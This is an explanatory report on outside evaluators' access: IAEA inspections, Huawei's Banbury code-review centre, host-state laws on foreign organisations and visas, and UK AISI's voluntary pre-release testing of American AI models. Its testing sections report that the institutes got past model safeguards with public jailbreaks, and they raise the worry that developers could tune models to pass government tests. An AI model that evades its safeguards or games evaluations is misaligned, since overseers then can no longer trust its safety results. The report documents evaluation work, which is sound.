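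North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and the next month announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of its Yongbyon reactor, then expelled them again in April 2009. Since then, the agency has had to follow the programme from outside the country, mostly with satellite images.

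Iran stayed in the treaty and reduced access in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying an additional agreement that had let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, and in 2022 it removed surveillance cameras. In September 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. The agency protested, but standard inspection agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, a right Iraq never had.

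Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Some inspectors returned in August. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume the rest of the work, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. At the end of 2025 inspectors still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. As in Iraq, a military attack by other countries did more damage to inspection than any dispute over the inspectors' conduct.

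### Who ran the centre in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier to British telephone networks in the 2000s. The government feared that China could use the equipment to spy on Britain or shut down its networks. Officials agreed with Huawei that people the government trusted would examine the equipment, rather than banning it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

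The Chinese company Huawei owned and funded the centre, HCSEC. Its staff held British security clearances, however, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, came to set their technical work.

Huawei paid the centre's examiners, which created an obvious conflict of interest, and a parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement in 2013. The government responded by setting up an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior British cyber-security official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and other members from government and the telecoms operators. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* noted in 2020 that Ernst & Young had audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern. The centre also published damaging findings about Huawei, which is better evidence of its independence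 than the audit.

### How the centre checked Huawei's code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Huawei gave the centre the source code for products used in Britain. Analysts searched the code for weaknesses with automated tools and by hand, tested the equipment, and reported the flaws they found.

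The code in Banbury might still differ from the code in the network. To check, the centre tried to compile the source code and compare the result with the binary that Huawei had delivered. Engineers call a match "binary equivalence". Without a match, even a perfect review of the source code cannot guarantee that the equipment is safe. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably reproduce the binaries.

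This was one of the two main reasons the board's verdict changed. The other was that some products relied on outside software whose maker would stop supporting it in 2020, years before the products were due to be retired. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, gave "only limited assurance" of this. The board stressed that the centre had done its job, and that the concerns had come to light because the oversight was working.

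The next report, in March 2019, was harsher. Telecoms Tech News (2019) quoted it as saying that Huawei had made "no material progress" on the earlier problems. In one product, the analysts found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A programmer who fixes a flaw in one copy may easily miss the others. According to *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to the Chinese state.

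The distinction between accidental flaws and deliberate back doors offers only limited reassurance, because any capable attacker can exploit an accidental flaw, and a deliberate back door can look exactly like one. The centre found no proof of Chinese sabotage, but the code was too poor for it to rule sabotage out.

### Why good access did not settle the question

In January 2020 the British government let Huawei keep supplying equipment for the 5G mobile network, but excluded it from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. On 14 July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

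The centre had found nothing in those months to explain the change. In May the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. The NCSC expected the company to switch to unfamiliar chips and suppliers, and the centre could examine only what Huawei gave it. The NCSC therefore no longer believed it could vouch for Huawei's future products.

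The government also faced political pressure to drop Huawei. The United States had been urging its allies to do so, and in March 38 MPs from the governing party had rebelled over the issue. Relations with China then worsened over its new security law for Hong Kong. Many opponents objected to depending on a company that the Chinese government could give orders to, and no review of today's code can show what Beijing might demand in ten years. The HCSEC Oversight Board also had a narrow remit. It wrote in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) that it had "no direct locus" in Huawei's wider corporate strategy.

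That report came out after the ban and still described the risks as manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The centre kept working because Huawei equipment would remain in British networks for years. Its board published another report in 2021. By then the centre belonged to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a separate company within the Huawei group.

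### Why Huawei kept the door open and Iraq did not

Huawei had a commercial reason to keep admitting its examiners. It wanted to sell to British operators, and refusing access would have given the government an easy reason to ban it. Even embarrassing reports hurt it less than a refusal would have. Iraq also stood to gain from inspection, since a clean report was supposed to end the embargo on its exports. Once Iraqi leaders believed that the United States would keep the embargo in place whatever the inspectors found, they had little reason to tolerate them.

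AI developers are closer to Huawei than to Iraq, because they let testers in voluntarily and get something for it. But Britain has less leverage over them than it had over Huawei, which needed the British government's approval to stay in the network. An American developer can launch its model without British approval. If it refuses UK AISI access, it loses some free expert testing and perhaps some goodwill.

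Staffing also affected access. Banbury's analysts were British citizens with British clearances, so their own government had no reason to fear them, and Huawei had accepted them from the start. UNSCOM used experts on loan from a country openly hostile to Iraq. A British AI testing team could follow Banbury's example by hiring American citizens for its work in the United States. This would protect it against a rule aimed at individuals, such as the American ban on foreign persons in June 2026, but not against one aimed at foreign governments.

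Huawei's testing centre in Banbury was useful only as long as Britain was willing to buy from Huawei, and a US government decision helped to end that willingness. An evaluator that specialises in one developer's products takes on that developer's political risks, however good its access or funding.

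## Laws on foreign organisations, funding and visas, 2017–2026

A host state can stop a foreign evaluator without blocking access to any model. It can use its laws to refuse the organisation a licence, treat its staff as spies or unregistered agents, or cancel their visas. China, Hungary and the United States have all used such laws in the past decade, mostly against charities, consultancies, a university and social media researchers. An AI testing team with an office abroad would need the same kinds of permission.

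| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's overseas NGO law (2017) | Working in mainland China without registering or filing the activity, or endangering national security | The police | Closure, up to 15 days' detention, deportation, a five-year ban | Administrative review, then a court |
| China's anti-espionage law (as amended in 2023) | Obtaining secrets, or other data bearing on national security and interests | State security agencies | Fines, detention, prison, deportation with a ten-year ban | Review, then a court, but deportation is final |
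| Hungary's higher education law (2017) | Running a foreign university without a treaty or without teaching in its home country | The government, which signs the treaty, and the education office | No new students, then loss of the licence | Hungarian courts; the European Commission can sue Hungary |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (1938) | Doing political work in the US for a foreign principal without registering | The Justice Department | A court order to comply, or up to five years in prison for wilful violations | Defence in court |
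| US foreign-policy ground for exclusion and deportation | Entry or presence that could seriously harm US foreign policy | The secretary of state | Refusal of a visa, detention, deportation | Almost none for visas; immigration courts and then a federal appeals court for deportation |

### Registration with the Chinese police

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect on 1 January 2017. It put the police in charge of foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits, most of which had previously worked without clear legal status. To open a representative office, an organisation must first find an approved Chinese sponsor. Otherwise it can work through a Chinese partner, which files the planned activity with the police. Each filing covers up to a year.

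An evaluator's hardest task would be finding a sponsor. A foreign non-profit can't open an office in China without one, and NAMRU-2 lost its laboratory after losing its local defender. A ministry that sponsored a foreign AI tester would share the blame for anything the tester did and gain little. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules. A university laboratory might therefore avoid the need for a sponsor, but an independent non-profit such as METR would have a weaker case.

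The Chinese government said the law gave foreign groups a clear legal status and protected those that acted lawfully. Three United Nations human rights experts called for its repeal in 2016, before it took effect, because they feared the police would use its vague prohibitions against critics.

In December 2018 Chinese state security officers detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. Days earlier Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the request of the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Kovrig's employer had never registered under the 2017 law, so any work its staff did in China was illegal. China released him in September 2021, on the day Meng was allowed to go home. The missing registration probably had little to do with Kovrig's detention, but it gave Beijing a legal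 argument to use in its dispute with Canada over Meng.

### The anti-espionage law and the raid on Mintz

China's older anti-espionage law covered state secrets and intelligence. The amended version, in force since 1 July 2023, adds "other documents, data, materials or items" that relate to national security and interests, but does not define those interests. State security officers can search a suspect's devices and stop the suspect from leaving the country. Someone they punish can ask for a review within 60 days and then go to court, but a foreigner whom the state security ministry deports cannot appeal.

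Chinese officials said that spies had changed their methods and that ordinary businesses had nothing to fear. Foreign companies and the US government objected that nobody could tell in advance which data were off limits. An AI evaluator would have particular trouble because its own tests would create data that concerns national security by any interpretation, such as a measurement of how well a Chinese model breaks into power-grid software.

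The raid on the Mintz Group took place before the amended law was passed, though people often cite it as an example of that law at work. Mintz is a New York firm that investigates companies and individuals for clients considering doing business with them. The authorities raided its Beijing office on 20 March 2023, five weeks before the legislature passed the amendment, and detained all five of its Chinese employees. The foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of illegal business operations. That summer, Beijing's statistics bureau fined it about $1.5 million for carrying out surveys without approval. Mintz maintained that it had operated lawfully. In March 2025 it announced that China had released all five employees.

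China needed only a licensing rule on data collection to close the office of Mintz, a foreign investigator, and did not publicly accuse anyone of spying. The raid also suggests that employing local staff does not always protect a foreign-run office. British staff made Huawei's testing centre in Banbury acceptable to the host state, but Mintz also had local staff, and they went to jail.

### Hungary's law and the university that left

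Central European University (CEU) had taught in Budapest since the early 1990s and awarded degrees accredited in New York State. Its founder was the financier George Soros, whom Prime Minister Viktor Orbán treated as a political enemy. In April 2017 the Hungarian parliament took a week to pass a law requiring every foreign university to be covered by a treaty between Hungary and its home country, and to teach in that country too. CEU had no American campus, so it did not meet the second condition.

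CEU set up courses with Bard College in New York State to meet the second condition, but it could not sign a treaty itself. Hungarian officials negotiated a text with New York, but the government never signed it. The government did sign one with Maryland for another American college. In December 2018 CEU announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna, and it began teaching there the following autumn.

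The government argued that it was closing a loophole that let CEU award American degrees without operating as a university in America, and that a treaty protected students against fraud. CEU's defenders replied that almost every other foreign institution could comply and that the law was really aimed at CEU.

On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's conditions violated academic freedom under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and broke the country's trade commitments at the World Trade Organization. The judges objected in particular to the treaty condition, because Hungary could decide for itself whether anyone met it. The European Commission had opened the case in April 2017, within weeks of the law passing, but the ruling took three and a half years. By then the university had been in Vienna for a year, and it stayed there.

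A Hungarian law passed in June 2017 required most associations and foundations that received more than 7.2 million forints a year from abroad (a little over €20,000) to register as foreign-supported and print that label on their publications. The EU Court of Justice ruled against the law in June 2020, and Hungary repealed it the next year. A similar rule in the United States would apply to METR because of its British funding.

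### Foreign agents in Washington

The United States has no general rule of that kind. The closest law is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. It applies to anyone who does political work or public relations in the United States at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its direction or control. That term includes private organisations and individuals abroad as well as governments. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days and then report its contacts and payments every six months.

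Registration requires paperwork and attaches a label that few researchers want, but it doesn't forbid any work. The recipient of a foreign grant has to register only if it also acts for the donor. Scientific and academic work is exempt unless it involves political activity. An American non-profit that tests models with British money therefore probably doesn't have to register. If UK AISI asked it to lobby Congress for British access to American models, it would need legal advice on whether to register.

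In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI had broken this law. The centre is a British non-profit that researches AI policy and does not mainly test models. Cruz argued that foreign groups were trying to bring strict European-style regulation to the United States, and that Americans should know who was behind it. The objection to his request is that policy institutes normally publish research and talk to officials, and that treating this as foreign influence would discourage American agencies from consulting any expert abroad. No charge or order to register is known to have followed. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued a memo telling prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under FARA for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. The memo lowered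 the risk for private researchers, though a later attorney general could reverse it with another.

A hostile inquiry can damage even an American organisation without anyone being charged with a crime. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, lost its funding and leadership and wound down after a congressional subcommittee subpoenaed it and private plaintiffs sued it.

### Visas and the charge of censorship

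The most recent American measures apply to individuals. US immigration law lets the secretary of state exclude or deport a non-citizen whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". The secretary can't base this on opinions or associations that would be lawful in the United States unless he personally decides that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. He must notify four congressional committees of any exclusion made under this exception.

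On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would use this power against foreigners who censored Americans. The fullest public account of what followed is in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. An internal memo gave examples of censorship, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms for not removing content. These are government actions, and in July the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian supreme court justice and several colleagues.

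In December the department extended the policy to private work. It sent a cable telling consular officers to review the work histories of applicants for the H-1B, the visa that technology companies typically use for skilled staff. If the officers found work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety" (the industry's name for the teams that deal with abuse on a platform), they were to look for grounds to refuse the visa.

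That month the European Commission fined the social media platform X about $140 million under the EU's Digital Services Act. Rubio called the fine an attack on all American tech platforms. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, about penalties. The other four led private organisations. Clare Melford's Global Disinformation Index had rated news sites by their risk of disinformation, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg ran a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse.

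The fifth was Imran Ahmed, a Briton who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives in the United States as a permanent resident with an American wife and child. His organisation had published reports on hate speech and pressed advertisers to leave platforms that carried it. Rubio had already declared him deportable on 19 December, without warning him. TRT World's *'I won't be bullied away from my life's work'* reports that Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers gave a further reason, accusing Ahmed of collaborating with the Biden administration to turn the government against American citizens. The European Commission called the measures unjustified and defended its right to regulate.

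Ahmed sued on 24 December. The next day a judge barred the government from detaining him while his case went on. His lawyer said the government could not deport a green card holder "simply because it doesn't like what he has to say" (Dawn's *Deportation of UK social media campaigner blocked* (2025)).

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a non-profit with about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy as a whole in March 2026. In its complaint, the coalition argued that accusing private people of "censoring Americans" makes no sense, because the First Amendment restricts only the government (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026). The administration replied that the coalition could not sue because it had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The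 administration also said that the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments to censor.

On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy until the case is over. He accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. But the government's lawyers could not connect the private researchers among the five to state power, and when he pressed them they said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those examples. Boasberg concluded that the policy probably punished one side of a debate, since it did not penalise foreigners who called for less moderation.

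He also found that the coalition had suffered harm. It had suspended its in-person events in the United States, and some foreign members had stopped speaking in public or narrowed their research. The evidence came mostly from the coalition's own filings, so it is better evidence that researchers were afraid than of how much work was lost.

The suspension applies to everyone, not only the coalition's members, but it doesn't decide any individual's case. The secretary can still act against someone on grounds unrelated to protected speech. At the end of November 2026, the policy was still on hold and the coalition was waiting for a ruling on its request to clarify the order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

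Ahmed did worse. On 8 September Judge Loretta Preska dismissed his suit, although she thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She had no power to hear it because of a recent appeals court ruling. In *We will not be silenced* (2026), his organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, quotes her remark that Rubio had decided "without a hint of irony" that making Ahmed deportable for his advocacy was necessary to protect free expression. She temporarily left the order against detaining him in force, and his lawyers asked her to extend it.

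Preska may have meant the ruling on Mohsen Mahdawi, a Palestinian green card holder whom the government also wants to deport on foreign-policy grounds. The appeals court held that a district judge had lacked the power to release him (ACLU of Vermont, *Appeals Court Says Federal Court Lacked Jurisdiction to Release Mohsen Mahdawi*). In November, Mahdawi was still arguing that detention and deportation are separate questions, and that a judge can review his detention while the deportation question is pending (Setty 2026, *Mahdawi Tells 2nd Circ. It's Not Barred From Detention Review*).

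If he is wrong, people in Ahmed's position must first go through the immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department. They can reach an independent court only by appealing against a deportation order, and could be detained in the meantime. Khaleej Times' *Palestine activist Khalil asks top US court to hear case* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether this route is required. Both the administration and Mahmoud Khalil, another Palestinian activist, asked the Supreme Court in the autumn to hear cases that raise the question.

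How soon a testing team can challenge a policy in court can depend on whether the organisation or an individual tester sues. Boasberg let an organisation sue because the organisation held no visa and so had no immigration court to go to. An American evaluator that lost foreign colleagues under a similar policy could probably sue on the same grounds. In some parts of the country, a British tester facing deportation would have to go through immigration court first.

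### Which laws have reached AI researchers

American visa restrictions have affected AI researchers because of their nationality and institutions rather than for testing models. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to bodies that the US government associated with China's military. American scientists told The Wire China in 2026 that visa restrictions and the memory of the China Initiative still hindered work with Chinese colleagues. The initiative, a programme against economic espionage, had mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. The US export order of June 2026 also singled people out by nationality, but it restricted their use of models rather than their presence in the country.

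The censorship policy came close to affecting AI evaluators. Ahmed's organisation tests AI products, and it reported in 2026 that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days. But Rubio had declared Ahmed deportable before that report, for work on social media. The December cable could have covered an engineer who had worked on trust and safety at an AI company, but no model evaluator is publicly known to have been refused a visa under it. The government's lawyer assured Boasberg that people with no ties to a foreign government had nothing to fear. That assurance would not cover the staff of UK AISI, who work for a foreign government, although measuring whether a model can help build a weapon is very different from asking a platform to delete posts.

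Nobody is known to have used the two Chinese laws or FARA against an AI evaluator, and Cruz's request is the closest anyone has come. Hungary's treaty condition applied only to universities, but another host state could impose a similar condition on testing laboratories. The outcome would then depend on whether a court could act before the laboratory had to leave.

### Contact that continues

Private organisations sometimes restrict foreigners more than the law requires. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, belongs to a foundation in San Diego. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included Huawei and the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott and withdrew travel funding.

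The NeurIPS organisers reversed the rule after four days and apologised. They said they had meant to refer only to a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Chinese institutions had produced more papers at the previous year's conference than American ones, so the organisers had a strong reason to correct the mistake quickly. A small foreign evaluator that a cautious legal department cut off by accident would have far less influence.

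After the reversal, the China Association for Science and Technology, which helps assess scientists' careers, kept its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026. Some Chinese researchers told The Wire China that they or their colleagues might stay away because taking part could look disloyal.

Chinese and American AI safety specialists still talk to each other despite all this. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed its technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026), summarising a Politico report in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*, writes that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington. The Americans wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did. Google DeepMind had taken part in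 discussions that Concordia hosted.

In May 2026 a group of specialists from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. One of the visitors warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. The visits consisted of briefings and conversations, which require only a short-term visa and an invitation. Neither account mentions a visitor testing an unreleased model.

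## British testing of American models by consent, 2023 to spring 2026

By 2024 UK AISI was testing unreleased American models for the British government, although no law entitled it to. It got access because a prime minister asked three chief executives, and kept it by being useful to the companies and careful not to anger them.

### A promise made in Downing Street

In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Each agreed to let a new British task force test his company's latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). When Sunak announced the deal in June, he said the companies would give "early or priority access", a phrase the two sides had negotiated without negotiating what it meant in practice.

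British officials then asked for the models' weights. With a copy on secure government computers, they could have studied a model's workings and asked it about nuclear secrets without the company watching. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also worried that giving the weights to Britain would make it harder to refuse other governments, democratic or not. The officials realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

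Because the tests ran on the companies' own servers, employees might have been able to read the British questions and adjust the models to pass. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Britain had to trust the companies not to keep logs, since any logs would have been on their machines.

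The testers used harmless stand-ins for secret material. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. That is plausible for laboratory technique, but some secrets, such as a weapon's design, may have no harmless equivalent.

### What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the institute there. Ten countries, the European Union and the main American developers backed the statement on testing in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

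The statement favoured the country where a model was developed. In it, governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". For OpenAI and Anthropic, that meant the American government. Only a weaker sentence supported a British role, by preserving governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model was in use. The participants set no deadline for giving access and no penalty for refusing it. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported the British AI minister as saying that the government planned no AI legislation in the next session of parliament.

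In February 2024 the companies that had agreed to testing were asking how long it would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to China Daily's summary of a Financial Times report. People close to them also pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of a British test.

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wrote in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested. The institute relied on press reports. Google may have been the exception, because TIME later reported that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra model before launch and found no significant new risks.

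It is unclear whether the other companies broke their promise. The phrase "early or priority access" set no date, so a company that gave UK AISI access shortly after launch, ahead of other researchers, could argue that it had complied.

UK AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). TIME could confirm that the institute had tested at least three of them before launch.

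### The US–UK agreement of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes. According to the published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

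Nothing in the summary gives Britain a right to test any American model. The last phrase also makes sharing subject to American export law and to any contract in which a developer forbids the US institute to pass on a result.

The agreement was still useful, because it gave the British testers a partner inside the US government. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a nearly final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. In August the US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. It planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). By then UK AISI had also announced its San Francisco office.

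### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-documented pre-release test from this period was of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The British and American institutes tested it together. For access, Britain relied on the promise made to Sunak, and the United States relied on its August agreement.

UK AISI did most of its preparation before it received a model. It designed its experiments and drafted the form of the report so that it could start testing at once, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October. It gave each main company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and let only named individuals see the material.

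Anthropic supplied a pre-release version of the model that could use software tools, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) built agents around it. The testers' program sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with an action. The program carried out that action in a sealed virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

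The testers first practised on a separate set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own setup that might make the model look weaker than it was. They fixed those faults and ran the full tests, then found and corrected a few more bugs when they reviewed the results.

The institutes say only that they had "a limited period of access". In its planning, UK AISI expected a light, automated exercise to take one to two weeks, including the report. It expected a deep exercise with expert attackers to need several weeks for the testing alone.

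US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these main scores:

| Task | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
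| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The finding on safeguards was clearer, because both institutes got past the version they tested. The American institute mostly succeeded with jailbreaks that were already public.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published them four weeks after it, on 19 November. The US institute published its biology results, in which the model mostly scored well below human experts on research questions, but UK AISI withheld its own. UK AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

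Both institutes said that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release, and they had no power to delay the release. Anthropic could have ended the test at any time by switching off their access, and either government could have withdrawn its own institute.

### The test of o1

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way before its release on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that OpenAI gave them an early version that did not have all of its planned safeguards and had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The testers spent part of their limited time working around these faults, then reran all the tests. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published at launch, confirmed that the tests had taken place but left out the results.

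On the American set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On the British apprentice-level challenges, o1 and the best comparison model both solved 46%. The comparison models on the British challenges were the upgraded Sonnet and the three models it had been compared with a month earlier, when none of the four scored above 36%. The testers had probably allowed more attempts or built better agents since then. A ten-point rise without any new model is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores. It also shows what testers can miss when they have only a few days to find the best setup.

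### Why developers agreed, and why they hesitated

The developers got skilled testing for free. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team (the group that attacks models to find weaknesses), told The New York Times that his team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it has done.

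Governments also know things that companies don't. When Britain founded the institute, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". The agreement to keep classified material out of the models reduced this advantage but didn't remove it, because a tester who knows which step in making a weapon is hardest can still ask about a harmless version of that step. For the o1 test, the Americans had specialists from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, read through the model's hacking attempts.

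Testing by a respected outsider also helped a developer's reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the institutes in their launch documents. The developers risked little, because UK AISI could neither block a product nor declare it unsafe for release. They may also have hoped that cooperation would keep stricter rules away, as *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) suggested.

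The companies had already withheld their model weights from the British because they worried about trade secrets and about setting a precedent. Other information could still leak. The institute used code names and restricted lists partly to reassure the companies, and it also hired specialists to try to break into its own systems.

These worries probably explain why testers got less than they wanted. In October 2024 UK AISI asked for a helpful-only version of each model, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to fine-tune, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the institute had received only the shallowest access to the June version of that model, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That argument relies on Anthropic's silence, but the October requests suggest that UK AISI did not always get these things.

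Britain had little leverage over American developers and also hoped that AI companies would invest in the country. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Like METR, UK AISI had a reason to soften its criticism because it needed to stay on good terms with developers, but it did report that it could "routinely" get past Anthropic's safeguards.

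Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, as TIME later confirmed, shared it with UK AISI only afterwards. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* describes an open letter sent in response that August, in which 60 British politicians asked Google to clarify its AI safety commitment. They could do little more than write a letter, because no British law required Google to share the model.

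### Washington's change of direction in 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI and changed its mission. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. But Lutnick also told it to guard American technology against burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments, and to assess AI systems built by America's adversaries.

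British testing did not fit that description of foreign regulation, because UK AISI couldn't order a company to do anything. The two institutes kept working together. But the new mission made it riskier for Britain to secure access through legislation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, and such a law could have required them to share models or information with UK AISI. It would also have made UK AISI part of a foreign regulatory system of the kind its closest partner in Washington now had instructions to resist. Britain had passed no such law by spring 2026.

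Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 it also barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it did not serve, wherever the subsidiary was located. Anthropic argued that the law could force a Chinese parent company to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that basing a subsidiary in Singapore did not prevent this. The objection is that ownership is a crude measure of control, and that the rule cuts off firms that have done nothing wrong.

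Anthropic aimed this rule at commercial customers, and it did not affect Britain. But a testing company with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even to the public interface. The reasoning behind the rule could also apply to UK AISI. Anthropic excluded companies because a foreign government might give them orders, and UK AISI already takes orders from one. UK AISI was protected because Anthropic and Washington regarded Britain as a friend, but no contract guaranteed that they would.

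### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times.

The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In 2024 it had expected even a light exercise to take one to two weeks, so it had probably received the model before the announcement or become much faster since. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the report as a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The New York Times gives a more exact account of the institute's results that spring. One test was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which models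 from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need. CEPA's version may go further than the evidence, because the attack was on a test network rather than working infrastructure such as a power station.

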